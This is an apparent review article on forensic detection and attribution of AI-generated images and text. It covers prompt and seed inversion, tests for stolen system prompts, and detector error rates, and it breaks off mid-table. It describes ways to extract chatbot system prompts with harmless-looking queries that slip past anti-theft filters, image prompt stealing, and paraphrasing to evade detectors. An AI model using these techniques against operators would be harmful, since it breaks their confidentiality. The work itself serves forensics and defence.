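# Detecting AI-generated content from traces of its inputs and production pipeline

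## What traces are and how their value as evidence is measured

Programs that generate pictures, speech, text and code leave traces in their output. A trace is something recoverable from the output that shows how it was produced and that nobody put there on purpose. For example, the final layers of an image generator can leave a faint regular pattern in the pixels, and a language model's word choices follow statistical patterns. Interest in traces grew with the misuse of generators. In *DNA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point to the fabricated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon and argue that accountability requires both knowing that an image is synthetic and finding the model that made it.

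### An image from prompt to upload

A conditioning input is anything that steers a generator, such as a prompt, a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a reference picture or a voice recording. A prompt leaves traces in the content. If someone asks a text-to-image service for a harbour at dawn, the boats, light and style in the image are evidence of the prompt's wording, but only weak evidence, because many prompts could produce much the same harbour.

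A reference picture leaves a closer link, because an analyst who still has it can compare it with the result. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* tested this in June 2026 on six commercial services that rework an uploaded picture. It reports that a method using the original picture identified the right service 51% of the time, while two methods using only the output did so 22% and 37% of the time. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

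Most current image generators start from random noise, which is determined by a single number called the seed, and remove it step by step until a picture remains. They do this in a compressed numerical form of the image, called the latent, and the finished latent still partly resembles the initial noise. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) uses this resemblance to compare candidate seeds. Its method converts the image back into a latent, generates the noise for each candidate seed, and measures the mean squared difference between that noise and the latent.

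The network that removes the noise, often called the backbone, holds most of what distinguishes a model from related models. Wang and colleagues added fresh noise to an image's latent and had each candidate model predict that noise. The model that had produced the image tended to predict it most accurately. The decoder then turns the latent into pixels. It is half of an autoencoder, and the other half, the encoder, turns pixels into a latent. An image that came from a decoder barely changes when an analyst passes it through the same autoencoder, while a photograph changes more.

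Wang and colleagues conclude that the decoder identifies the model family and the backbone identifies the exact variant, since variants within a family often share a decoder. Pandey qualifies this in *Déjà VAE* (November 2026). On images from versions 1.3, 1.4, 2 and XL of Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, a score computed with the exact decoder caught 94–100% of the images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Scores computed with near-identical versions of the same decoders caught 7–42%. (For XL, Pandey identified the matching version only after the fact.) So a decoder identifies a family only while the family's members share it, and a minor update can be enough to prevent a match.

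Then the user crops, resizes or filters the harbour picture and posts it. One resize followed by re-saving as JPEG, or a mild blur, lowered the performance of Pandey's trained detectors by 19–27 percentage points. Social networks and messaging services process every upload in similar ways; *INSIGHT* (2025) lists downsampling, recompression and reduced colour information among the usual steps. Re-saving also leaves marks that analysts can sometimes use to work out where a file has been.

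### A text from prompt to upload

To generate text, a language model calculates how probable each candidate for the next word or piece of a word is, and a sampling step picks one by chance. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) lists what shapes the result: the model version, the prompt, the system instructions, the sampling settings, any fine-tuning (further training on special material), documents that the system looked up, translation, and later revision. The prompt and the looked-up documents leave traces in topic, structure and sometimes wording. The model's preferences also show in the choice of words and constructions. Sampling settings control how often improbable words appear, which affects perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a given language model.

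Copying an essay into another file preserves every word, so uploading damages the traces in a text far less than those in an image. Revision is a greater threat to traces in text, because people rewrite machine drafts and use models to polish their own, sometimes over several rounds. Tools around the model can also leave traces. For example, a coding agent is a language model that edits a software repository and submits the changes itself, and it leaves patterns in how it packages its work as well as in the code.

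### Traces, watermarks and records

A provider can also mark its output deliberately. A watermark is a signal embedded in the content, such as Google's SynthID. Provenance metadata is a record attached to the file, to which the C2PA standard, Content Credentials, adds cryptographic signatures. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes both as precise when present but limited to cooperating generators, and a screenshot, crop or re-encoding can strip them. Both also depend on the provider's honesty. *FARE* (2026) points out that a provider who controls the watermark can stamp it on another generator's output, and Schnell that a valid signature does not make the recorded history true or complete. Provider logs are another alternative, but they also require the provider's cooperation.

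Papers in this field use terms inconsistently. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that some papers call a planted trigger a fingerprint and others call the same trigger a watermark. They distinguish the two by how an analyst checks the evidence. A watermark requires a key and a matching detector, while a fingerprint requires reference material and a measure of similarity, so its verdict is usually probabilistic. In their terms, a model fingerprint is a trace that is stable across one model's outputs and differs from the traces of other models. Many papers on images call methods that rely on traces "passive" and methods that rely on embedded signals "proactive".

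### Three questions about the same file

Detection asks whether content is AI-generated at all. Model attribution asks which model produced it, and input recovery, which papers also call inversion, tries to reconstruct the prompt, seed or other input. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) explain in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* that detection needs cues that generated images share and real ones lack, whereas attribution needs only something that is stable within a source and differs between sources. A perfectly convincing image may therefore still be attributable. Input recovery needs a way to test candidate inputs against the output, so an analyst usually wants access to the generator itself.

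Difficulty also depends on what the analyst knows beforehand. In a closed set, the true source is known to be among the candidates, and the analyst picks the best match. In an open set, the source may be a model the analyst has never seen, so the method must be able to return "none of these". Livne and colleagues found this hardest for fine-tuned variants of known models, because a variant inherits its family's fingerprint and their classifier confidently assigned it to another model in that family. Access to the model or detector also matters. White-box methods use its inner workings, such as its weights or autoencoder, and black-box methods do not.

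None of the three answers identifies a culprit. Schnell separates three steps that people tend to treat as one: from a resemblance to a kind of source, from that source to what a particular person did, and from that act to the breach of a rule. Each step needs its own evidence. Even the label "AI-generated" needs a definition before anyone can measure an error rate, because a text that a person outlined and a model drafted could be counted as either human-written or AI-generated.

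### The camera precedent

Attribution from unintended marks is older than generative AI. The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in their sensitivity to light because manufacturing is imperfect, and the pattern of these differences, called photo-response non-uniformity or PRNU, stays the same from one photograph to the next. *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise* (Lukás, Fridrich and Goljan, 2006) introduced the method of identifying a camera from this pattern. An analyst takes a few dozen photographs from one camera, runs a denoising filter over each, and subtracts the filtered version from the original, leaving a residual that is mostly noise. Combining the residuals averages out the scenes and leaves the sensor's pattern, which the analyst correlates with the residual of the questioned photograph. The usual score compares the correlation at the correct alignment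 with the correlation at wrong ones, and researchers commonly accept a value above 60 as a match.

The method gained acceptance through large tests such as *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009), which covered over a million images from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. Police forces adopted it, and it was used as evidence in an American federal court in 2011. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification*, later compared more than 33,000 photographs from 45 smartphone and 25 camera models and found high false-alarm rates for most brands, including Samsung, Huawei, Canon and Nikon. They suspected that heavy processing inside modern devices caused the errors, but could not tie them to particular models, firmware or image content.

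In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (October 2026), Loison, Bammey and colleagues studied camera fingerprints in 30 recent phones from Apple, Google and Samsung. Phones of the same model shared part of their fingerprints, which inflates the score for phones that didn't take the picture. Subtracting the average score against other phones of the same model and software version improved attribution, so the individual signal is probably still there. With so few phones, the researchers could compare methods only at a false-positive rate of 5%, which they call too high for casework. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen had earlier dealt with forgery in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, where attackers copy one camera's fingerprint onto another camera's picture.

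Image generators have no sensor, but in 2018 two groups found that they also leave stable patterns in their images. Both groups studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. In *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018) applied the method used for cameras. They averaged the residuals of 512 images from a GAN that turned oranges into apples, and did the same for a GAN that generated kitchens. Each average showed a regular, nearly periodic pattern. Correlation with these patterns separated the two models' images almost perfectly (AUC, a measure explained below, of 0.990 and 0.998). In a larger test with 20 GANs and two cameras, 90.3% of attributions were correct. The patterns of networks with the same architecture were weakly correlated, much like those of phones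 of the same model.

Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, trained a classifier to find the fingerprints instead. It sorted images into real photographs and the output of four GANs with 99.43% accuracy on faces and 98.58% on bedrooms. Even a change in the random starting weights altered the fingerprint. The classifier could distinguish ten copies of one GAN that shared an architecture and training data but started from different weights, with 99.14% accuracy on faces. Added noise or JPEG compression cut accuracy on the ten copies to about 9%, which is chance level for eleven classes, and further training on distorted images raised it to 93% and 88% respectively. This fix assumed the defender knew which distortion to expect, and all of these tests used a closed set. By 2022, *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* had applied the same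 averaging of residuals to newer generators that work by removing noise, including Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2.

### From a score to a conclusion

A detector usually returns a score, and its operator sets a threshold above which an item counts as AI-generated. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-generated items above the threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other items above it. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random AI-generated item above a random other item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The equal error rate, common in speech research, is the error rate at the threshold where the FPR equals the share of AI-generated items missed, and lower is better. A detector with a high AUC or a low equal error rate may still catch very little when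 its threshold is set for an FPR of one in 10,000.

These figures say how a detector treats items whose origin is known. Whoever receives a flag needs the reverse, the precision, which is the share of flagged items that are flagged correctly. It depends on the base rate b, the share of AI-generated items (or, in attribution, of one model's items) in the material. AI-generated items with a flag make up b × TPR of everything examined, and false alarms make up (1 − b) × FPR. Hence:

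precision = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

The same reasoning has a second form that suits a single disputed item better:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the item. If only the base rate b is known, they are b / (1 − b). The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is under one hypothesis than under another. For a flagged item it is TPR / FPR, and the two formulas then agree. For an unflagged item it is (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR), which is below one for any useful detector. A display that reads "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled model score or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made, as Schnell notes, so it is not necessarily a likelihood ratio or a posterior probability.

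Any detector's accuracy also has a limit. Schnell considers a detector that uses the exact probability of every text under a human source and under an AI source. If both sources are equally common, its average error is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common. Better algorithms move a detector's error toward this minimum, but only more evidence, such as a longer text, can lower the minimum itself.

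In practice the false-positive rate is the weak point, because it varies with the people and material being examined, so a rate measured in one setting is poor evidence of the rate in another. Schnell recounts a 2023 test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native writers. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI edits. Detectors that another group built specifically for essays from a standardised graduate admissions test showed no bias against non-native writers.

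The likelihood ratios from two detectors can be multiplied without adjustment only if their findings are independent under each hypothesis. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) checked this on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, where every flag counts as false. Binoculars and an open version of Pangram both flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 that independence predicts. On text with AI involvement, however, they flagged the same items more often than independence predicts. Multiplying their ratios therefore understates the evidence that a page is AI-generated when both detectors flag it, and overstates that evidence when only one does.

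Some high detection scores do not come from traces. Every real photograph in Chameleon, a widely used collection of web images, is exactly 500 pixels wide, and Pandey found only one of its 11,170 generated images at that width, so a detector could separate the two almost perfectly by width. Singh and colleagues could separate real faces from generated ones in one of their own test sets by the JPEG header alone.

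The base rate is often the hardest number to find. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence is limited. A forensic analyst can still report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the editor or judge who knows the rest of the case.

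## Recovering the prompt behind a generated text

Given a prompt x, a language model f assigns a probability to every text it could write. The text y that a reader receives is one random draw from that distribution, which papers write as y ~ f(x). Input recovery goes the other way, from y to x. In theory, Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(x | y) = P(y | x) × P(x) / Σ P(y | x′) × P(x′)

By Bayes' rule, the probability that prompt x produced text y is P(y | x)P(x) divided by the sum of that product over every possible prompt. P(y | x) is the probability of the text under the prompt, and P(x) is how likely the prompt was beforehand. Nobody can compute the sum, so researchers either search for probable prompts or train a second model to guess them. Comparing two suspected prompts is much simpler. An analyst who can run the model computes P(y | x) for each and divides one by the other to get the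 likelihood ratio.

### Why many prompts fit one text

Different prompts can produce the same text. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2". Longer texts leave fewer candidates, but rarely only one. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) therefore define the solution as the set of all prompts whose output comes within a chosen distance of the given text. They sampled seven prompts for a single chatbot answer about competitors' prices. One matched the original, "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?" Another asked only for a list of pricing strategies, and a third asked about the strengths and weaknesses of such strategies. Some of the seven involve contacting a competitor and some do not, which could matter a great deal in a dispute over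 what the user intended.

How far an analyst can narrow the set of possible prompts depends on what they can see. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a model processes a prompt, it turns the tokens into long lists of numbers called hidden states, and different prompts produce different hidden states. Recovery from hidden states is nearly complete, at least for short prompts and a small model. In July 2026 Słowikowski and Majewski, in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2, a model from 2019. With a narrower set of candidate tokens, the rate was 66.9%. But only someone who runs the model, or part of it, can see its hidden states.

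The next level is the model's probabilities for each candidate next token, some of which commercial interfaces return on request. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) measured how recovery falls as fewer of these probabilities are available, using prompts of one to three random tokens and TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters. With all 50,257 probabilities for a single output token, the search found 99.9% of the prompts. With the 100 highest, it found 91.8%. With the text alone, it found 0.7% from one output token and 16.7% from a hundred. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) showed that probabilities from several successive tokens add more evidence. Its method compresses the probabilities without loss so that the model recovering the prompt can use many steps at once,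 and in one case exact recovery rose from 17% to 60%.

Someone who can question a chatbot repeatedly sees only text, but can collect many outputs that share one hidden system prompt. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) found that recovery improved with each additional output up to about 64, and barely changed between 64 and 256. Varied outputs also helped. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.5 to 1, which makes outputs less varied, reduced the overlap between recovered and true prompts from 56.9 to 45.0 on BLEU, a 0–100 measure of shared word sequences.

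Recovering the prompt is hardest for someone who has only one text and no probabilities from the model, such as a teacher with a suspicious essay or an investigator with a threatening post.

### Searching for the exact prompt

Skapars and colleagues treat recovery as a search for the prompt that reproduces the recorded output. Their method, called SODA, needs the model's weights and works best with its probabilities. For a candidate prompt x′ it computes a mismatch:

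Φ(x′) = Σᵢ d( p(· | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁), p(· | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )

For each output token i, the first term is the model's probability distribution for that token under the candidate prompt, the second is the recorded distribution, and d measures the distance between them. The true prompt gives a mismatch of zero. Trying every prompt is infeasible, because a ten-token prompt has 50,257¹⁰ possibilities. SODA instead replaces the token at each position with a weighted mixture of all tokens in the vocabulary, starting from equal weights. It runs the model on the mixture, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the mismatch, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

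After each adjustment, SODA also shrinks the underlying values towards zero, which keeps it from settling on one token too early. It then picks the highest-weighted token at each position and checks whether the resulting prompt gives a mismatch of zero. If it does, the search stops. Otherwise it continues, clearing the optimiser's memory every 50 steps and restarting from random values every 1,500. The shrinking matters most, as exact recovery dropped from 79.5% to 20.0% without it.

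SODA's 79.5% recovery rate comes from 10,000 prompts of one to ten random tokens on TinyStories-33M, with access to the full probabilities for one output token. The best rival method reached 19.7%. SODA's rate fell from 98.5% for five-token prompts to 13.6% for ten-token prompts. The number of parameters mattered less than prompt length. GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters was about as easy to invert as the version with 85 million. On Qwen-2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters and a vocabulary three times as large, SODA recovered 42.4% of five-token prompts and none of nine tokens or more.

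Prompts in ordinary language were easier to recover than random tokens, because the model's training makes it informative about such text. On TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 95.7% of prompts taken from children's stories like those in the training data, and 87.6% of those taken from Reddit comments. With 100 restarts it recovered some natural prompts of up to 17 tokens, though these are individual examples and don't give a success rate. From 5,000 more realistic inputs of 15 to 24 tokens that contained invented personal data, SODA recovered no input in full and 139 tokens of the personal data, less than 1% of the total.

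SODA's matches are reliable if the analyst has the output token probabilities. In a test with prompts of up to three tokens, none of its matches was wrong when it had the two highest probabilities for each output token. With text alone, 98.2% of matches were wrong for a single output token. This share fell to 15.0% with 25 output tokens and to zero with 50 or more, because few short prompts can lead to the same long text. The text-only search also assumes that the model always chose the most probable token, which is usually not the case in chat services.

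Skapars and colleagues propose using SODA to defend against slander, where someone publishes a harmful text and falsely claims that a company's model wrote it. Because the company has the model's weights, it can search for a prompt that produces the text. A match would be strong evidence that the model can produce it. A failed search is much weaker evidence that it cannot, since the prompt may be longer than the length the analyst set in advance, or the search may have missed it. On TinyStories-33M, SODA found about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, so a failed search there would be informative. No comparable rate exists for a real chatbot, whose input includes a system prompt and often a long conversation.

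### Training a model to work backwards

A trained inverse model is faster and can recover longer prompts, but its answers are not certain to be correct. Zhang and colleagues built an early one, output2prompt. They collected 64 outputs from Llama-2 for each of 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned T5, a general text-to-text model, to write the prompt when given the outputs. To recover system prompts, they sent four harmless requests, such as asking the chatbot to describe itself in 16 short sentences. These look like normal use, so filters against prompt theft would not catch them.

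*Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) needs no training but works less well. It asks an existing language model to guess the prompt from five outputs and then improves the guesses. When Suhail and colleagues ran its strongest version, the guesses shared almost no exact wording with the true prompts, scoring 0.3 out of 100 on token F1, a measure of shared tokens.

Suhail and colleagues' own method, PTP, trains a new model to predict the previous token instead of the next one. The researchers first had the target model generate 256 tokens starting from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. One round of this produces about 38 million tokens and takes about an hour on one high-end graphics processor. They then reversed the token order in every sequence, trained the new model from scratch on the result, and fine-tuned it on 400 real user prompts with the target model's answers. To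 recover a prompt, the new model reads an answer in reverse and continues it, and reversing the continuation gives the prompt. PTP needs only one answer and no access to the target model's weights or probabilities.

On 100 held-out user prompts and Qwen3-0.6B Chat, PTP scored 63.6 on token F1, while the best-trained version of output2prompt scored 21.0. But output2prompt was slightly closer in meaning, with a cosine similarity of 89.4 against PTP's 86.1. PTP's wording scores also fell when the prompts or the model were unfamiliar. When the researchers fine-tuned it on one collection of prompts and tested it on another, BLEU was 25.8, compared with 63.1 in the main test. On answers from Llama-2 7B, token F1 fell to 12, although cosine similarity stayed at 84.

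Ye and colleagues observe that a model that can turn prompts into answers already holds much of what it needs to do the reverse. Feeding the answer back into the model does not work, giving a BLEU score of 4.75 in their test on GPT-2. They therefore trained a small encoder that turns one or more answers into vectors, which the unchanged model reads as if they were its own input before writing out the prompt. The encoder first learns to give similar vectors to different answers from the same prompt and dissimilar vectors to answers from different prompts. It then learns from pairs of answers and true prompts. Because the original model writes the prompt, 20–30% of the training data was enough to match output2prompt. However, the analyst needs the model's weights, and the same encoder worked less well on other models, with BLEU falling from 41.8 on Llama-2 7B to 27.0 on Qwen2-7B.

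### Same words or same meaning

These papers use two measures that can give opposite results. Exact match is the share of prompts recovered word for word. Cosine similarity compares numerical summaries of two texts' meaning, so a paraphrase scores high. The table shows both for each method's main test. The tests used different models and prompts, so the results can't be used to rank the methods.

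| Source | What the analyst sees | Model | Exact match (%) | Cosine similarity (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skapars and colleagues | all probabilities for one output token | TinyStories-33M | 79.5 | 94.3 |
| Skapars and colleagues | 25 tokens of text | TinyStories-33M | 3.6 | 63.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 texts from one prompt | Llama-2 Chat 7B | 21.1 | 96.7 |
| Suhail and colleagues | one text | Qwen3-0.6B Chat | 64.8 (probably tokens) | 86.1 |
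| Ye and colleagues | one text | Llama-2 Chat 7B | 10.4 | 82.1 |
| Ye and colleagues | eight texts from one system prompt | Llama-2 Chat 7B | 0.4 | 92.8 |

The 64.8 for PTP probably counts individual tokens. It cannot be the percentage of prompts recovered word for word, because each of those prompts would score 100 on token F1 and the average token F1 would be at least 64.8, but it is 63.6.

High similarity scores also have to be compared with a baseline. In the text-only test by Skapars and colleagues, one method scored 61.5 on cosine similarity without recovering any token in the right place. A score in the eighties is therefore less impressive than it sounds, though still well above chance.

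The last row matters most for hidden system prompts. Ye and colleagues recovered only 0.4% of them word for word (two out of 500), while GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 94.2% as matching in meaning. A recovered prompt with the same meaning is good enough for cloning a chatbot, but it is poor evidence of what an operator wrote, especially where a single word, such as "never", changes the instruction.

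### Testing for a known system prompt

Someone who already has a system prompt can ask the narrower question of whether a particular chatbot is running it. Operators have reason to ask because attackers can often get a chatbot to disclose its instructions and then reuse them. In *PromptCOS* (2025), the owner watermarks the prompt in advance, adjusting it so that a secret question brings out a chosen answer. Other tests rely on unintended traces.

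Prompt Detective (Levin et al., 2025) is a test of whether two systems have different prompts. Kröger and Barkett used it in *Don't Change My View* (2025) to look for hidden political and religious steering. An analyst sends the same questions to both systems several times and converts each answer into a numerical summary of its meaning. The analyst then averages the summaries for each system and computes the similarity of the two averages. Next, the analyst pools both systems' answers to each question, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and computes the similarity for each split. If the real similarity is lower than nearly all the random ones, the two systems probably have different prompts.

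Kröger and Barkett added religious instructions to short system prompts and kept some prompt pairs identical as controls. On GPT-4o the test caught 73 of 77 changes with one false alarm in 23 controls, and on Claude Sonnet 4 it caught 76 of 77, also with one false alarm. It made no errors in 50 comparisons with Grok 4's long published prompt, though all the altered cases used the same biased version. Trivial changes, such as a typing error in the system prompt, can also trigger the test.

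This test suits an auditor who wants to know whether a provider has changed something, but it is a poor fit for an owner who suspects theft. It can find either that two prompts differ or that there is "insufficient evidence", so it cannot show that they are the same. If a thief rewrote a few lines of a stolen prompt, the test would find the two prompts distinct.

*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) describes a test for whether a chatbot uses a stolen system prompt. The prompt's owner sends the same questions to their own chatbot and the suspect, collects three answers to each question from both, and measures how similar the two sets of answers are. The owner also measures how similar their own chatbot's answers are to those given under an unrelated prompt from the same field. If the first similarity is higher than the second, this suggests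 that the prompt was copied. The second measurement is needed because two chatbots that answer the same factual question will give similar answers whatever their instructions.

The researchers generated 288,000 answers with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus. The average AUC was 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different models. Paraphrasing the stolen prompt did little to hide the copying, with an AUC of at least 0.889 in every test on Claude. Adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone lowered the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short, fixed answers, but made no real difference on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

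The paper's decision rule is less reliable than its AUC suggests. It declares a copy if the gap is positive on more than half of 25 questions, and Chen, Gao and colleagues estimate that this catches a copy more than 99.9% of the time. But they expect the average gap to be about zero when the suspect's prompt is unrelated. If positive and negative gaps are then equally common, the rule accuses an innocent operator half the time. Copies gave a positive gap on 78.6% of questions, so if the questions are independent, a stricter rule requiring at least 18 positive gaps would catch about 85% of copies with about 2% false alarms.

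A second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the "unrelated" prompts in the experiments set a different task from the original, while the copies kept the same task. If two companies independently wrote instructions for the same job, such as summarising contracts, the method would probably flag one prompt as a copy of the other.

### Using the inferred prompt to detect AI text

Prompt recovery can also serve detection. *IPAD* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a text written by a model from the inferred prompt should resemble the disputed text more closely if the disputed text is machine-written than if it is human-written. A model infers a prompt from the disputed text, and GPT-3.5 writes a new text from that prompt. A second trained model then compares the two texts and decides whether the disputed one is machine-written. An alternative version skips the new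 text and judges whether the inferred prompt fits the disputed text.

The researchers built all the trained parts from Phi-3 Medium, an open model by Microsoft. They trained the part that infers prompts on 45,400 pairs of texts and prompts, including 14,400 essays written by language models. They trained the comparison parts on 28,800 essays, half by students and half by models.

On essays of the same kind, the version that compares texts reached an F1 score of 97–99.9%, depending on the model that wrote the essay (F1 combines precision with the share of machine texts caught). The version that judges the prompt reached 98–99%. On unfamiliar material (research abstracts, news, stories and reviews), the version that compares texts averaged an AUC of 95.7%. It scored lowest on reviews, at 89.3%.

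Since IPAD outputs only yes or no, its AUC is the average of the share of machine texts it catches and the share of human texts it clears. It also has no threshold that users could raise to reduce false accusations. If the error rate were the same for machine and human texts, an AUC of 95.7% would mean a false-positive rate of 4.3%. Where one text in ten is AI-generated, about 71% of flags would then be correct. For reviews, about 48% of flags would be correct.

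Paraphrasing, a common way to evade detectors, hurt the version that judges the prompt much more than the version that compares texts. On essays rewritten by a dedicated paraphrasing program, the prompt-judging version caught 75.1% and the text-comparing version caught 95.4%. On the unfamiliar material, their AUCs after paraphrasing were 82.7% and 95.9%, respectively.

These figures all come from tests on models from 2024 or earlier. ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, Qwen-turbo and Llama-3-70B wrote the essays, and GPT-3.5 did the rewriting. Newer models write differently, and the IPAD paper gives no evidence on how well the comparison works on them.

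Another weakness in the idea behind IPAD is that a student who answers a set essay question also has a prompt, and a good answer fits it. When the researchers replaced the trained comparison with standard similarity measures, the measures correctly identified only 42.6% and 61.2% of the human essays as human-written. Asking ChatGPT for the verdict in two different ways identified 33.2% and 12.5%. Resemblance to the inferred prompt or the regenerated text is therefore weak evidence by itself, and IPAD's accuracy comes largely from training on thousands of labelled essays.

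Regeneration still helps, since a model trained on the disputed text alone, or on the inferred prompt alone, did much worse than either version of IPAD. The regenerated text probably serves as a sample of how a model would write about the same subject, which lets the comparison focus on style. If so, IPAD mostly detects differences in how models and people write, and the inferred prompt keeps the topic constant.

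Chen, Feng and colleagues present the inferred prompt as evidence that users can check. Ten participants rated this openness highly in a study that used one human-written and one machine-written article. The study did not measure whether seeing the prompt helped anyone judge correctly. A plausible prompt could also make a false accusation more convincing, since IPAD infers a prompt for human essays as well.

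The experiments also did not include attacks designed specifically to beat IPAD. The paraphrasing, altered prompts and small text changes all came from existing test collections that target detectors in general. An adaptive adversary would try to make the regenerated text a bad reference. According to the paper, IPAD may fail to reconstruct prompts that contain worked examples. A student who pastes in three of their own old essays and asks for a fourth in the same style would be using such a prompt.

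## Recovering the prompt and the random seed behind a generated image

An analyst can usually recover the gist of a prompt from the image, but rarely its exact wording. A candidate seed either matches the image or doesn't, and some popular software has few enough possible seeds for an analyst to try them all.

### From seed and prompt to picture

When someone asks for a harbour at dawn, the software first feeds the seed into a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that expands one number into a long series of random-looking ones. This series fills the latent, which has 65,536 values for a 512 × 512 picture in Stable Diffusion 3.5. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers as well. At each step, the backbone predicts the noise with the prompt as a guide, and a rule called the sampler removes some of it. In DDIM, a common sampler, one step is:

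ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − āₜ) × ε) / √āₜ

zₜ₋₁ = √āₜ₋₁ × ẑ₀ + √(1 − āₜ₋₁) × ε

Here zₜ is the latent with t steps to go, ε is the predicted noise, and āₜ is a fixed number that rises during generation from near 0, when the latent is almost all noise, to near 1 at the end. The first line subtracts the predicted noise to estimate the finished latent, ẑ₀. The second adds back a smaller amount of noise for the next step.

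Neither line involves chance, so the same model, settings, prompt and seed give the same picture, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a different formula, and some samplers add fresh noise at each step, but that noise also comes from a random number generator.

### Why a prompt search needs the seed

Many recovery methods search for the prompt by generating a picture from a candidate prompt, comparing it with the target, and keeping the changes that bring the two closer. In September 2025 *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* measured how much the seed interferes with this comparison. For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers compared the original picture with one made from the same seed and one altered style term, and with another made from the same prompt and a different seed. On LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for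 identical pictures, the median distance from the original was about 0.4 for the altered term and 0.7 for the different seed. A search that uses the wrong seed may therefore reject a correct style term because objects in the generated picture are in different places from those in the target.

Approximations of the starting noise were too inaccurate to solve the problem. Style terms mattered more than the noise only when the mean squared difference between the guessed and the true noise was below about 0.1. An unrelated seed gives a difference of 2.0, and the best numerical approximation tested reduced this only to 1.0.

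A wrong seed matters less in practice than these figures suggest. When the researchers reran their prompt search on 50 prompts with a wrong seed, its scores fell by only 5% on average. Searches can also compare images by content instead of layout. Measured with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space according to their meaning, the gap between the effects of altering a term and changing the seed was narrower (median distances of 0.12 and 0.19), and the two ranges overlapped.

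### Subject and style

A typical prompt names a subject and then adds modifiers, which are terms that set the style, lighting or apparent medium. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the example of a prompt for two Mickey Mice talking in a concert hall, followed by the modifiers "sculpture, hyperrealistic". The modifiers hold most of the commercial value, because a buyer on a prompt marketplace can change the subject and keep the style. They are also harder to recover than the subject, since different terms can produce much the same look.

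Four recent methods recover both the prompt and the seed, and they differ mainly in what they require. *PROVE* (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) requires only the image and off-the-shelf models. One model describes the scene, a detector locates the objects, and the first model then describes each object from a close crop. CLIP checks each claim against its crop, and PROVE drops any claim that matches the crop clearly worse than the object's name alone. Counts and positions come directly from the detector.

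*PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also needs a generator to query. It first adjusts a captioning model by trial and error until the model's prompts produce pictures like the target, which mostly recovers the subject. Another model then rewrites the prompt and adds style terms, and the method keeps the variants whose pictures are closest to the target.

Prometheus, a method by Zhao and colleagues, uses a freely available generator as a stand-in for the one that made the image. A captioning model describes the image hundreds of times, and Prometheus collects phrases from the captions, such as "during a sunset". These phrases and a fixed list of style terms together covered 95.8% of the modifiers in the original prompts, compared with 77.8% for the list alone. Prometheus then tests the most promising terms one at a time on the stand-in and keeps those that help, which takes about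 two minutes per prompt.

PromptPirate, the method in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, requires the most information: the exact generator, its settings and the seed. It starts with random sets of style terms, generates a picture from each set with the recovered seed, and recombines the most successful sets over 25 rounds. This takes about an hour per target picture, not including the search for the seed.

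The table compares each method with asking a model that can read images for a description. Scores for this much simpler method are in brackets. All scores are similarities with a maximum of 1, but they can be compared only within a row because the papers used different measures and test pictures.

| Source | Test | Image similarity | Prompt similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
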